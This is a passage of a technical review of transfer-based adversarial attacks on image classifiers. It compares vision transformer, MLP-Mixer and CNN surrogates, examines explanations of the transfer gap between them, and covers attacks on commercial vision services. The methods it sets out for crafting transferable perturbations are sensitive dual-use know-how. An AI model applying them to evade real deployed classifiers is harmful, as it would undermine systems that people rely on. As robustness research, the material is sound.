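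Most ViTs have a class token, an extra token that collects information from the patches in every block. The classifier normally reads only the class token from the last block. But the class token has the same size in every block, so the final classifier $g$ can read any of them:

$$F_k(x) = g\big(f_k(\cdots f_2(f_1(x)))\big), \qquad k = 1, \ldots, n$$

Here $f_k$ is the $k$-th block. A DeiT has 12 blocks, so it gives 12 predictions. The attack, called a self-ensemble, perturbs the image to make all 12 wrong at once. It also shortens some gradient paths, since the gradient of the loss from the third block passes through only three blocks to reach the image.

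The early predictions are poor, with accuracy close to zero in the first six blocks, because training never prepared those class tokens for the final classifier. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues therefore added a small module after each block, a step they call token refinement. The module arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14×14 grid, processes them with a convolutional ResNet block and averages the output. It then passes the class token through a linear layer and adds the average to it. They trained the modules for one pass through ImageNet with the original weights frozen. In DeiT-B, this raised the average accuracy of the 12 predictions by 16.7 points.

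The table shows how often the momentum attack fooled ResNet-152.

| Surrogate | Ordinary attack | Self-ensemble | Self-ensemble with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, normalized | 47.0% | – | – |
| DeiT-T | 45.6% | 45.6% | 54.0% |
| DeiT-S | 45.1% | 49.5% | 61.7% |
| DeiT-B | 44.7% | 54.3% | 70.2% |

With the self-ensemble, larger DeiTs become better surrogates, and DeiT-B overtakes VGG-19 without new training. Without the self-ensemble, the difference between DeiT-B and VGG-19 is small and depends on the attack. With FGSM, DeiT-B is already ahead, at 31.6% against 28.6%. The published PGD and input diversity results are less useful for this comparison because several VGG-19 figures are copies of those in other rows.

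The improvement from the refinement modules is harder to interpret because they add trained convolutional layers to the surrogate. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, the self-ensemble alone raised transfer by about 10 points on four CNNs and 11 points on five transformers. Refinement added another 16 points on the CNNs but only 9 on the transformers. The new layers may have made the surrogate's gradients more like those of a CNN, although transfer to one of the transformers was already near the maximum and had little room to improve.

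The self-ensemble alone is also less reliable at smaller budgets. With 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 8, it raised the transfer rate from DeiT-B to ResNet-152 by only 1.1 points, from 20.4% to 21.5%, while adding refinement raised it to 38.9%. In the same test, the self-ensemble alone raised the transfer rate to TNT, a transformer, by 25 points.

The self-ensemble suits some transformers better than others. Wei and colleagues ran it without refinement on their four surrogates, and it averaged only 32.2% on ViTs, compared with 26.2% for I-FGSM. They point out that PiT and Visformer have few or no class tokens to use.

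ResNet-50 can't use the basic self-ensemble either, because the number of channels differs between its stages, so the final classifier can't process the outputs of the earlier ones. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues added trained layers to solve this. Transfer from ResNet-50 improved, but by a smaller proportion than transfer from DeiT-S, which has a similar number of parameters. This suggests that using the outputs of several layers helps in general, but helps more in a transformer.

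### Momentum integrated gradients

Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, changed where the attack computes the gradient instead of how the gradient passes through the network. Their method uses integrated gradients, which researchers developed to measure how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. For pixel $i$, the formula is

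$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \xi(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\xi$$

where $b$ is a baseline, usually a black image, and $f$ is the network's output. In practice, the attack averages the gradient at 20 points between $b$ and $x$. It then adds momentum and takes a sign step.

Ma and colleagues argue that integrated gradients transfer well because they depend only on what a network computes, not on how it is built. But two networks with identical outputs for every image would have identical ordinary gradients as well as identical integrated gradients, so this property cannot explain why integrated gradients work better than ordinary ones.

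A simpler explanation is that the method averages the gradient over darker copies of the image. With a black baseline, $x_i - b_i$ is never negative, so multiplying by it cannot reverse the sign of the averaged gradient. Other attacks already average over darker copies, and they improve transfer from CNNs too.

The method was much more successful than momentum alone with a budget of 16, as the table shows. The CNN targets are DenseNet-201, a BiT and ConvNeXt, and the transformer targets are TNT, Swin and three ViTs.

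| Surrogate | CNNs: momentum | CNNs: integrated gradients | Transformers: momentum | Transformers: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 51.1% | 81.2% | 68.0% | 89.9% |
| VGG-19, normalized | 48.4% | 85.1% | 22.2% | 50.6% |
| Inception-v4 | 48.9% | 87.1% | 26.9% | 63.0% |

The two CNN surrogates gained at least as much as DeiT-B, so the method does not correct a problem specific to transformers. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, it also beat the refined self-ensemble with momentum by 11 points on CNN targets and 7 on transformer targets. However, it used 500 gradients per image (25 steps with 20 gradients each), while the refined self-ensemble needed 10 in its original tests. The main comparison does not include Pay No Attention or TGR, and the published tables cannot be combined to rank the methods because the surrogates and most of the targets differ.

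Like several other changes to the gradient, integrated gradients helped only over repeated steps. In a test of attacks transferred from DeiT-B to ViT-L, a single step along the integrated gradients succeeded on 13.9% of images, compared with 35.6% for FGSM, while the full method succeeded on 87.9%.

### Masking the layers of an MLP-Mixer

MLP-Mixer has no attention weights for an attack to ignore, but its layers still combine information from all the tokens. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed an attack called Maxwell's Demon to disrupt this mixing.

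The attack multiplies the input $I_i$ of each Mixer layer by a random mask $M_i$ of ones and zeros. For each layer, there is a 70% chance that the mask removes values, in which case it sets each value to zero with a probability of 0.2. In the other 30% of cases, it leaves the layer's input unchanged. On average, the attack therefore removes 14% of the values entering each layer.

Unlike Pay No Attention and TGR, this changes the forward pass and therefore the surrogate's predictions. It resembles dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and it keeps the attack from relying too heavily on any one combination of features.

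Lyu and colleagues used 1,000 images that all the models classified correctly. They ran the attacks for 50 steps with a perturbation budget of 16. Each cell in the table gives the momentum attack's success rate without masking, then with masking. Mixer-Glu is a Mixer with a different kind of MLP.

| Surrogate | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B | ResMLP-36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B | 21.3% → 41.6% | 9.6% → 22.6% | 8.7% → 22.0% | 12.3% → 38.7% | 21.5% → 52.2% |
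| Mixer-L | 16.9% → 26.5% | 7.0% → 12.4% | 4.9% → 6.2% | 2.8% → 5.9% | 8.5% → 13.6% |
| Mixer-Glu | 32.6% → 33.1% | 15.3% → 19.3% | 15.5% → 22.9% | 23.8% → 39.0% | 46.9% → 71.6% |

The largest gain with any attack was 38.0 points, for transfer from Mixer-L to ResMLP-36 with input diversity. An extended version, *Maxwell's Demon in MLP-Mixer* (2024), reports an improvement of up to 55.9%.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the attack works by breaking the mixing of tokens and channels, but their results do not isolate that mechanism. The mask covers a layer's entire input, including what the skip connection would carry past the mixing, and they did not report masking the token-mixing MLP alone. Masking also raised the success rate of attacks from Mixer-B by similar factors on ResNet-50 (2.4), ViT-B/16 (2.5) and ResMLP-36 (2.4). It therefore seems to make Mixer-B a stronger surrogate in general,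 not just against other MLP models.

Some of the gain from masking may also come from a weak baseline. Lyu and colleagues' momentum attack fooled ResNet-50 on only 9.6% of images, while in the tests by Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, the momentum attack on a Mixer-B fooled ResNet-152 on 32.7%. The two studies used different images and targets, but Lyu and colleagues also ran fifty steps rather than ten. Without any protection against overfitting, the extra steps could make the examples overfit the source model more, giving masking more room to improve transfer.

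The two studies also report different results for the self-ensemble on MLP-Mixer. Lyu and colleagues saw no significant effect until they added masking. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues used the average of the patch tokens in place of a class token, and transfer from Mixer-B to ResNet-152 rose from 32.7% to 49.8% with the self-ensemble alone, a larger gain than for DeiT-B. They note that Mixer's early blocks classify images better than those of some transformers, which would make the extra predictions more useful. The different numbers of steps might explain the discrepancy, but neither study tested this.

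### Do these attacks close the gap with CNN surrogates?

Pay No Attention and TGR improve transfer without changing the surrogate's weights or predictions, so ordinary attacks must make poor use of a transformer's gradient. This does not show that transformers would match CNNs as surrogates if both used better attacks. Testing that requires an improvement that can also be applied to a CNN.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues adapted TGR to ResNet-v2-152 by removing extreme gradients from its feature maps. The table compares the ResNet with their transformer surrogates on two targets. Each cell gives the success rate with momentum alone, then with TGR.

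| Surrogate | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-152 | 50.8% → 67.6% | 11.7% → 17.2% |
| PiT-B | 27.4% → 65.1% | 14.1% → 32.8% |
| Visformer-S | 36.6% → 55.3% | 16.6% → 23.3% |
| CaiT-S | 39.5% → 49.3% | 23.3% → 31.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.1% → 37.6% | 16.5% → 25.6% |

On the ordinary target, TGR reduced PiT-B's disadvantage relative to the ResNet from 23 points to less than 3, but ViT-B/16's grew from 25 points to 30, and CaiT-S's also grew. Most of PiT-B's disadvantage came from how the attack used the gradient. ViT-B/16's remaining disadvantage lies either in the features it has learned or in gradient problems that TGR only partly fixes. Forward propagation refinement also greatly improved transfer from ViT-B to CNNs, so a better attack could probably still narrow the gap.

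On the adversarially trained target, all four transformers were better surrogates than the ResNet even with momentum alone, and TGR widened each transformer's lead.

Integrated gradients changed the ranking in the other direction. With the momentum attack, adversarial examples from DeiT-B fooled DenseNet-201 on 57.8% of images, and those from VGG-19 on 56.1%. With integrated gradients, VGG-19 reached 95.7% and DeiT-B only 86.3%. On ConvNeXt, which tends to group with the transformers, DeiT-B stayed ahead, with 74.7% against 67.6% for VGG-19. Combining VGG-19 with the smaller DeiT-S gave average rates of 90.0% on the three CNNs and 92.5% on four transformers.

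## Tests of why transfer between CNNs and transformers is weak

Better attacks narrow the transfer gap between CNNs and transformers but don't explain it. Researchers have proposed that the gap arises because CNNs rely on finer detail than transformers do, respond to a pattern wherever it appears in the image, or combine information over shorter distances. A full explanation would account for both the low transfer from CNNs to transformers and the usually higher transfer from transformers to CNNs. In most of the tests, researchers attacked each network only with adversarial examples made on that same network, so the results are only indirect evidence about transfer.

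### Fine detail and coarse structure

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, and so is an adversarial perturbation. Low frequencies vary slowly across the image and form broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies change from one pixel to the next and form edges and texture. If perturbations made on a CNN are mostly high-frequency and a transformer barely responds to high frequencies, they will seldom fool the transformer.

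This simple form of the explanation predicts poor transfer in both directions, because a transformer's low-frequency perturbation would leave intact the high-frequency detail that the CNN depends on. Explaining the usual asymmetry requires a further assumption, for example that CNNs also respond to low frequencies.

Benz and colleagues compared ViTs, Mixers and ResNets by measuring their accuracy on filtered clean images. As more of the high frequencies were removed, the ResNets lost accuracy faster than the ViTs. The ViTs lost accuracy fastest when low frequencies were removed. The Mixers behaved like the CNNs in both tests. This is hard to reconcile with a frequency explanation of transfer, because Mixer-B's adversarial examples had fooled ViT-B about three times as often as ResNet-50's did, after correction for ordinary mistakes.

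Shao and colleagues filtered perturbations instead of images. They ran 40 steps of PGD on each network, kept only the low or the high frequencies of the resulting perturbation, and added that part to the image. The table shows accuracy with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Network | Clean images | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
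| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 73.8% | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% |

The low frequencies reduced accuracy by about the same amount in both networks, 20 points for ViT-B/16 and 19 for ResNeXt-50, while the high frequencies did much more damage to ResNeXt-50. The asymmetry would require this kind of pattern, in which the CNN responds to both bands and the transformer responds less to the high band. But neither network was tested on the other's perturbation. The high band also contains about 73% of the frequency components and the low band only 2%, so it is safer to compare networks within a column than to compare the two columns.

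Mixer-B and ConvNeXt-S respond to high frequencies much as ResNeXt-50 does. Yet when Hwang and colleagues clustered networks by transfer rate, ConvNeXt-T was grouped with Swin-T, and two MLP models were grouped with the DeiTs. Grouping networks by their sensitivity to high frequencies therefore gives different results from grouping them by transfer. This sensitivity also seems to depend heavily on the early layers, because ViT-B/16 became almost as sensitive as a CNN when it took its tokens from a ResNet.

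*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) restricts which frequencies the attack itself can change, whereas Shao and colleagues filtered each perturbation after computing it. The attack shifts the phase of an image's frequencies (roughly, where the peaks of each wave fall). On ResNet-50, an attack limited to high frequencies was stronger than one that could use all frequencies, but on ViT-B the high-frequency attack was the weakest. The ResNet-50 result partly reflects how well the attack searched, since the unrestricted attack could in principle have found the same high-frequency changes.

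Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed high frequencies from finished adversarial examples. With only low frequencies left, CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 classified adversarial and clean images about equally well, while ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-B scored 10 to 20 points lower on the adversarial images. Chen and colleagues found the same tendency on two other datasets of small images and with four attacks.

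Frequency maps that Aldahdooh and colleagues present in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* seem to contradict this. ResNet-50's perturbations centre on low frequencies, while those of ViTs spread across the whole spectrum. The researchers infer that a wider spread makes a network more robust, because an attack has to alter more frequencies to fool it. But the maps come from a few example images, and under one attack the ResNets' perturbations spread more widely than those of the two smaller ViTs.

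The results of their smoothing tests on 1,000 images fit the usual account better. PGD with a budget of 4 fooled ResNet-50 on 98.7% of images and ViT-B/16 on 99.5%. Replacing each pixel with the median of its 3×3 neighbourhood lowered the error to 61.4% for ResNet-50 but only to 97.2% for ViT-B/16. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, lowered it to 27.9% for ResNet-50 and 90.2% for ViT-B/16. VGG-16 was an exception among the CNNs, with an error of 94.1% after the median filter and 73.8% after compression. Its perturbations may be coarser, or the smoothing itself may have reduced its accuracy more.

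Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, measured the gradients directly. The ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy was 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for ViT-B/16. They describe this as almost a twofold gap, but it means that high frequencies make up 64% of one gradient's energy and 47% of the other's. If the two gradients had the same pattern within each band, their cosine would be

$$\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.47} + \sqrt{0.36 \times 0.53} \approx 0.99$$

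So a difference of this size in the balance between two bands would hardly reduce alignment. If the gradients of a ResNet and a ViT are nearly orthogonal, as Liu and colleagues found for pairs of CNNs, this must be mainly because their patterns differ within the bands. A finer division of the spectrum might show a larger mismatch.

### Changing the frequencies and measuring transfer

A direct test would change the frequencies that a network or an attack uses and then measure transfer. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports such a test with models trained on filtered images. The more high frequencies the filter removed, the fewer adversarial examples transferred between these models and a regular one, in both directions. This supports the idea that relying on different frequencies reduces transfer, but it gives no reason to expect weaker transfer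 in one direction than the other. Heavier filtering also discards more information, so the decline could be partly due to worse classifiers.

Wang, Gao and Xu's results include another partial test. One of their baselines is the translation-invariant attack, which smooths the gradient by averaging and so weakens its high frequencies. They made the adversarial examples on ResNet-50, with a budget of 16, from 5,000 images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. The rates therefore include images that the targets would have misclassified without an attack. The last column shows results for the smoothed attack combined with their own method, Season.

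| Target | Momentum | Smoothed gradient | Smoothed gradient with Season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five CNNs (average) | 79.5% | 66.6% | 83.5% |
| Swin-T | 45.7% | 31.6% | 49.1% |
| Mixer-B | 37.2% | 34.4% | 45.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 29.3% | 29.3% | 40.4% |

Smoothing lowered attack success by 13 points on the CNNs and did not lower it on ViT-B/16. This fits the claim that the fine detail in ResNet-50's perturbation works on other CNNs but is of little use against a ViT. However, success fell as much on Swin-T as on the CNNs, so the division is not simply between CNNs and transformers. The comparison is fair only if both attacks used momentum. If the smoothed attack did not, some of the drop comes from the lack of momentum, and smoothing may have helped against ViT-B/16.

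To explain the asymmetry, Shao and colleagues suggested that high-frequency patterns are specific to one network and that ViT examples transfer better because they contain fewer of them. They did not test this explanation, and the same rates are evidence against it. If it were correct, smoothing ResNet-50's gradient should have improved transfer, but it reduced transfer to all five CNNs. This suggests that CNNs share many of their high-frequency weaknesses.

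Season splits the gradient into a smooth part and the remaining fine detail. It steers the detail towards pixels where the surrogate's gradient is small, which are often in the background, and removes any overlap between the two parts of the perturbation. Wang, Gao and Xu argue that this keeps the CNN's bias towards texture from disrupting the coarse structure needed to fool ViTs. Adding Season to the smoothed attack restores high frequencies and improves transfer to ViT-B/16 by 11 points, so fine detail may still be useful against a ViT. But each part takes its own full-size step, so some of the gain could come from larger changes within the same perturbation budget.

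With momentum instead of smoothing, Season added 5.5 points on ViT-B/16 and 3.7 on the CNNs. Wang, Gao and Xu tried five CNN surrogates on a smaller set of 1,024 images, and the average change over all eight targets ranged from −0.6 to 3.6 points. These modest gains give limited support to the idea that mixed frequencies cause much of the gap. All the surrogates were CNNs, so the experiments did not test transfer from transformers.

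Attacks that emphasize lower frequencies work better only against some targets. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found a significant benefit only against defended models. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) presents an attack on ViTs that strengthens middle and low frequencies, and notes that it performs markedly worse when the targets are CNNs. This drop fits the simple frequency explanation, but the attack also suppresses gradients specific to the surrogate, so the frequencies may not be the cause.

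### Recognizing a pattern anywhere in the image

A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so it tends to recognize a feature wherever it appears, a property called shift-invariance. An attack on a CNN can therefore repeat one harmful pattern across the whole image. If a transformer is sensitive to that pattern only in certain places, most of the copies will have little effect on it. A CNN, however, could respond to a harmful pattern wherever an attack on a transformer placed it. This mechanism would predict the usual asymmetry, although Benz and colleagues propose it only as a reason why CNNs are easier to fool directly.

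Benz and colleagues trained a CNN, a fully connected network and a ViT, each with between 4.5 and 5 million parameters, on just two images. Each image is its own class and shows one black stripe on a grey background, vertical in one image and horizontal in the other. They then attacked the networks with C&W and a similar attack, DDN, and measured the Euclidean length of the changes to the images.

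| Network | Pattern of the perturbation | Size with C&W | Size with DDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | stripes repeated across the image | 12.55 | 17.36 |
| Fully connected | one stripe at the centre | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| ViT | square patches | 27.82 | 59.99 |

The stripes ran in the direction of the other class, as expected. The CNN needed the smallest change under both attacks. The exact sizes are less reliable. DDN and C&W both search for the smallest change, so they should roughly agree, but DDN's change to the ViT was more than twice the size of C&W's. An earlier workshop paper, *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* by Benz, Zhang and colleagues, gives 13.91 instead of 17.36 for the CNN under DDN.

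An experiment with two images can show very little about ordinary classifiers. A network could separate the images by the direction of the stripe or by a single pixel that is black in one and grey in the other. Training does not favor either rule, so the perturbations mostly reflect the network's design, initial weights and training settings. The experiment reasonably illustrates what each design tends to do before it has learned much. But ImageNet's training images show objects in many positions, so a ViT trained on them can learn to recognize objects in all those positions, which a ViT cannot learn from two fixed stripes.

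Benz and colleagues also don't report whether perturbations transfer between the three networks. They could have tested the mechanism more directly by trying the CNN's perturbation on the ViT and the ViT's on the CNN. In the workshop paper, they partly attributed the weakness of CNNs to shift-invariance, but in the later version they call the link "vague" and ask for more work.

In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh and colleagues cut two pixels from each edge of an adversarial image and stretched the rest back to full size, which moves most of the perturbation slightly. The error fell from 98.7% to 86.8% for ResNet-50 but only from 99.5% to 96.4% for ViT-B/16. This goes against the simplest version of the idea that position matters less to CNNs, which predicts that their adversarial examples should survive the change better than those of ViTs.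 However, stretching also blurs fine detail, so the test mixes the effects of position and frequency. Shifting the image by whole pixels without resizing it would separate them.

The squares in the ViT's perturbation suggest another possible cause, the grid of patches. Benz and colleagues also saw tiles in universal perturbations (single patterns that fool a network on most images) made on ViTs and Mixers. However, they found that a shared grid is not enough for universal perturbations to transfer well. Mixer-B and ViT-B both use 16×16 patches, but Mixer-B's perturbation fooled ViT-B on only 16.6% of images, 7 points above ViT-B's ordinary error. On ResNet-50, which has no such grid, the perturbation's fooling rate was 24 points above the ordinary error. For ordinary adversarial examples, stems did help to predict transfer in Hwang and colleagues' study.

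### Mixing over short and long distances

The first layer of a ViT or an MLP-Mixer can combine information from the whole image, which the early layers of a CNN cannot do. Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, propose that adversarial examples made on CNNs fail on these networks because the examples do not exploit long-range connections. If so, adding such connections to a CNN surrogate should make its examples transfer better, especially to transformers and MLP models.

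Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 with the momentum attack fooled DenseNet-121 on 58.62% of images, but ViT-B on 6.82% and Mixer-B on 11.58%. The attack ran for 50 steps with a perturbation budget of 8 on 5,000 correctly classified images.

To add long-range connections, Wu and Luo rearrange the values in some channels of one layer at each attack step. One version shuffles the positions in a channel at random, so a value can move anywhere in the feature map. The other swaps each value with one of its four neighbours. Both versions change the surrogate's predictions but add almost nothing to the running time.

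The table shows the average of the published rates for each group of targets. The basic attack is I-FGSM without momentum. The table also includes linear backpropagation for comparison.

| Targets | I-FGSM | Linear backpropagation | Random shuffle | Neighbour swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven CNNs | 34.3% | 55.4% | 50.1% | 60.4% |
| Four transformers | 4.3% | 11.1% | 16.1% | 25.5% |
| Three MLP models | 7.9% | 14.9% | 19.0% | 30.8% |

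Neighbour swaps raised the success rate by 26 points on CNNs, 21 on transformers and 23 on MLP models. The similar gains could mean that rearranging features makes ResNet-50 a stronger surrogate for all three model types, perhaps by stopping a 50-step attack from overfitting, as random masks seemed to do for MLP-Mixer.

Rearranging features seems to remove something that particularly limits transfer from ResNet-50 to other architecture families. The random shuffle did 5 points worse than linear backpropagation on CNNs but 5 points better on transformers. When Wu and Luo combined neighbour swaps with input diversity, which already reduces overfitting, the swaps added only 12 points on CNNs but 21 on both transformers and MLP models. CNN targets had less room to improve, but at 55% with input diversity alone, they were still far from 100%.

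It is much less clear that the weak transfer comes from a lack of long-range mixing. Swapping neighbouring values in the feature map moves each by only one position, yet adversarial examples made this way transferred better to every target than those made by shuffling the whole map. Wu and Luo say that both methods create long-range connections, but they also credit neighbour swaps with preserving local context, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of long-range mixing as the cause.

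The random shuffle also affected fewer channels than the neighbour swaps (6% on average, compared with 30%) and was applied later in the network, after the fifth block of layers rather than the second. When Wu and Luo varied these settings, neighbour swaps remained better, and the random shuffle worked only when it affected a small share of the channels. Too much shuffling may destroy the features, which would hide any benefit from long-range mixing.

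Neighbour swaps might instead work by blurring the exact position of small features. The attack would then have to use coarser patterns in ResNet-50 rather than precise local ones, which would make this a frequency effect. Comparing the spectrum of the perturbations with and without the swaps would test this. Swapping values 1, 2, 4 or 8 positions apart, in the same layer and the same share of channels, would test the effect of distance. If long-range mixing is the cause, transfer to ViTs should rise with distance, at least until the swaps damage the features.

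### Which explanations cover the asymmetry

Researchers have tested both frequency and feature mixing by changing a model or an attack and measuring transfer. The evidence for frequency is stronger, because training on different frequencies reduced transfer and smoothing the gradient affected CNN and ViT targets differently. Changing how the surrogate mixes features clearly improved transfer, but it may not have done so for the proposed reason. The evidence for shift-invariance comes from how a few perturbations look and from direct attacks.

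Low transfer from CNNs to transformers is easier to explain than why transfer is stronger in the other direction. A mismatch in the frequencies the models respond to lowers transfer both ways, unless CNNs also respond to the lower frequencies that affect transformers. Shao and colleagues' results with filtered attacks are consistent with CNNs doing so, but no result here shows this for transferred examples. Shift-invariance would predict the right direction of the asymmetry, but there is no direct test of its effect on transfer. Wu and Luo used only ResNet-50 as a surrogate, so their results cannot show whether differences in mixing also make transfer from transformers to CNNs stronger.

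An explanation based on architecture alone must also account for cases where the asymmetry changes. On CIFAR-100, Mahmood and colleagues found more transfer from ResNets to ViTs than the reverse, and Mamede and colleagues found no significant asymmetry between deepfake detectors with matched pretraining. The frequency explanation could account for these cases better than the other two, because the frequencies a network uses depend on its training as well as its design. To test this, researchers could train a ResNet and a ViT on the same data, make adversarial examples on each, and split every perturbation into frequency bands. They could then scale the bands to equal size and test each one on both networks to see which bands transfer in which direction.

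## Commercial services as targets, and how test design changes the rankings

Commercial services are a harder test for a surrogate than downloaded networks, because the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, training data or full list of labels. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked four such services and found no architecture family that was clearly the best surrogate. Su and colleagues had found VGG the strongest surrogate, but the two studies differ in their targets, attacks and measures of success. Later benchmarks on public networks show that such choices can change which architecture seems to transfer best.

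### Four image services

The services were Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. The researchers did not know which architectures they used. Amazon said its service kept learning from new data, so at least some of these networks have almost certainly changed since.

Mao and colleagues attacked 200 photographs of ten kinds of object and, in a separate task that Google did not offer, 200 faces that the services had to label as male or female. For each task they trained 18 ResNets, one for each combination of three depths, training with or without ImageNet pre-training, and ordinary, augmented or adversarial training data. Each ResNet was used with nine attacks, so ResNets account for 162 of the study's 180 combinations of surrogate and attack. The other 18 are enough for only one version each of VGG-16 and Inception-v3. The perturbation budget was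 0.1, or about 26 on the 0 to 255 scale, which produced some visible noise.

Success was hard to define because the services return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels differ from ImageNet's. For each kind of object, the researchers listed the labels they would accept from each service. They counted an attack as successful if no acceptable label scored above 50% on Google and AWS, or above 10% on Aliyun and Baidu. A drop in confidence from 55% to 45% would count as a success on Google, even if the correct label still came first. The success rates also include any images that the service would have got wrong without an attack.

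In linear regressions on the ResNet results, the target service alone explained 64.5% of the variation in success on the object task. Adding pre-training and the type of training data raised this to 65.6%, and adding the attack raised it to 89.9%. Adding the surrogate's depth made no visible difference.

### Depth and architecture family

On the object task, the three ResNet depths were within about 0.2 percentage points of each other on average. On the face task, ResNet-18 was about 1 point better than ResNet-34 and 2 points better than ResNet-50.

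Among the VGGs, VGG-16's examples had a success rate 7.8 points higher than VGG-11's, while the rates for VGG-13 and VGG-19 were within 0.1 points of VGG-11's. Mao and colleagues conclude that an intermediate depth works best. In a test on a local VGG-16 target, examples from ResNet-34 likewise succeeded more often than those from ResNet-18 or ResNet-50.

The VGG result is weak evidence about depth because it seems to come from one trained copy of each network. VGG-16's lead is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the regression treats its results for nine attacks on four services as separate observations when they all depend on the same weights. So the test shows that this particular VGG-16 was a better surrogate, and another training run might not repeat the result. The pattern is also odd for an effect of depth, since the best depth would have to lie in a very narrow range for VGG-13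 and VGG-19 to have no advantage.

The regressions do not include architecture family as a variable. Mao and colleagues compare VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-18 only in a bar chart, and conclude from it that no family dominates. But the regression coefficients allow a rough comparison of the VGGs with ResNets that had the same pre-training and ordinary training data. Averaged over the attacks and services, the estimated success rate is about 22% for VGG-16, 14% for the other three VGGs and 13% for the ResNets.

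VGG-16 was therefore a strong surrogate here too, but VGG-19 had almost no advantage over the ResNets, although it had been about as strong as VGG-16 in the study by Su and colleagues. A comparison that used only one network from each family could have given a different result with a different VGG.

The effect of pre-training the surrogate also depended on the definition of success. On the object task, pre-training made a service 2.0 points more likely to return the same wrong label as the surrogate, but made ordinary misclassification 1.8 points less likely.

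### Perturbation size and random noise

Attack success on the services had a correlation above 0.8 with the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Its correlation with the largest change to any pixel was at most 0.41, and almost disappeared after controlling for Euclidean length. This partly reflects the choice of attacks, since C&W, DeepFool and a third method make the smallest changes they can, while FGSM uses the full budget.

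To test the effect of perturbation size directly, Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1. They tried up to 1,000 random patterns per image and kept one that fooled the surrogate. The table compares the success rates of these patterns on the object task with those of FGSM, which makes changes of the same size. The FGSM column is an estimate from the regression coefficients for the ResNets.

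| Service | Average of nine attacks | FGSM | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 30% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 26% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 14% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 14% | 25.4% |

Random changes did better than FGSM on all four services. Taken at face value, this means the surrogate's gradient gave the attacker no advantage, so the surrogate's architecture could hardly have mattered. Liu and colleagues had found the opposite on public ImageNet networks, where a step along the gradient was far more effective than noise of the same size.

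However, the random patterns had an advantage because the researchers kept only those that fooled the surrogate. This selection favours images that are easy to misclassify, and the same study found that images the surrogate already got wrong produced more successful attacks. A fairer test would send the service an FGSM version and a noisy version of every image, whether or not they fooled the surrogate.

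### Which targets a test includes

With public networks, researchers can check how much a result depends on the choice of targets. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 attacks from seven surrogates on 18 targets, with a perturbation budget of 16. The targets were four CNNs, seven transformers, four spiking networks and three dynamic networks. A spiking network's units send a pulse only when their accumulated input passes a threshold. The dynamic networks first process a shrunken copy of the image and, if their confidence is low, process selected patches at full resolution.

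The table averages the published rates for examples made on ResNet-50, leaving out ResNet-50 itself as a target.

| Attack | CNNs | Transformers | Spiking networks | Dynamic networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34% | 3% | 45% | 8% |
| Translation-invariant | 29% | 5% | 48% | 26% |
| Momentum | 52% | 8% | 70% | 20% |
| Skip Gradient Method | 71% | 16% | 69% | 24% |
| Linear backpropagation | 80% | 11% | 83% | 23% |

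A test with only CNN targets would make all of these attacks look much more general than they are. It would also rank linear backpropagation above the Skip Gradient Method, although the Skip Gradient Method does better against transformers. Linear backpropagation does help against transformers, which Guo and colleagues had not tested, but success rates remain low.

The choice of targets can also reverse the ranking of surrogates. Yu and colleagues' rates with input diversity average as follows for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on nine other target models.

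| Surrogate | VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 | Six transformers | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68% | 10% | 29% |
| ViT-B/16 | 36% | 66% | 56% |

ResNet-50 is much better against the CNNs, and ViT-B/16 is much better against the transformers. ViT-B/16 has the higher overall average partly because six of the nine targets are transformers. Adding more CNN targets could put ResNet-50 ahead on that average.

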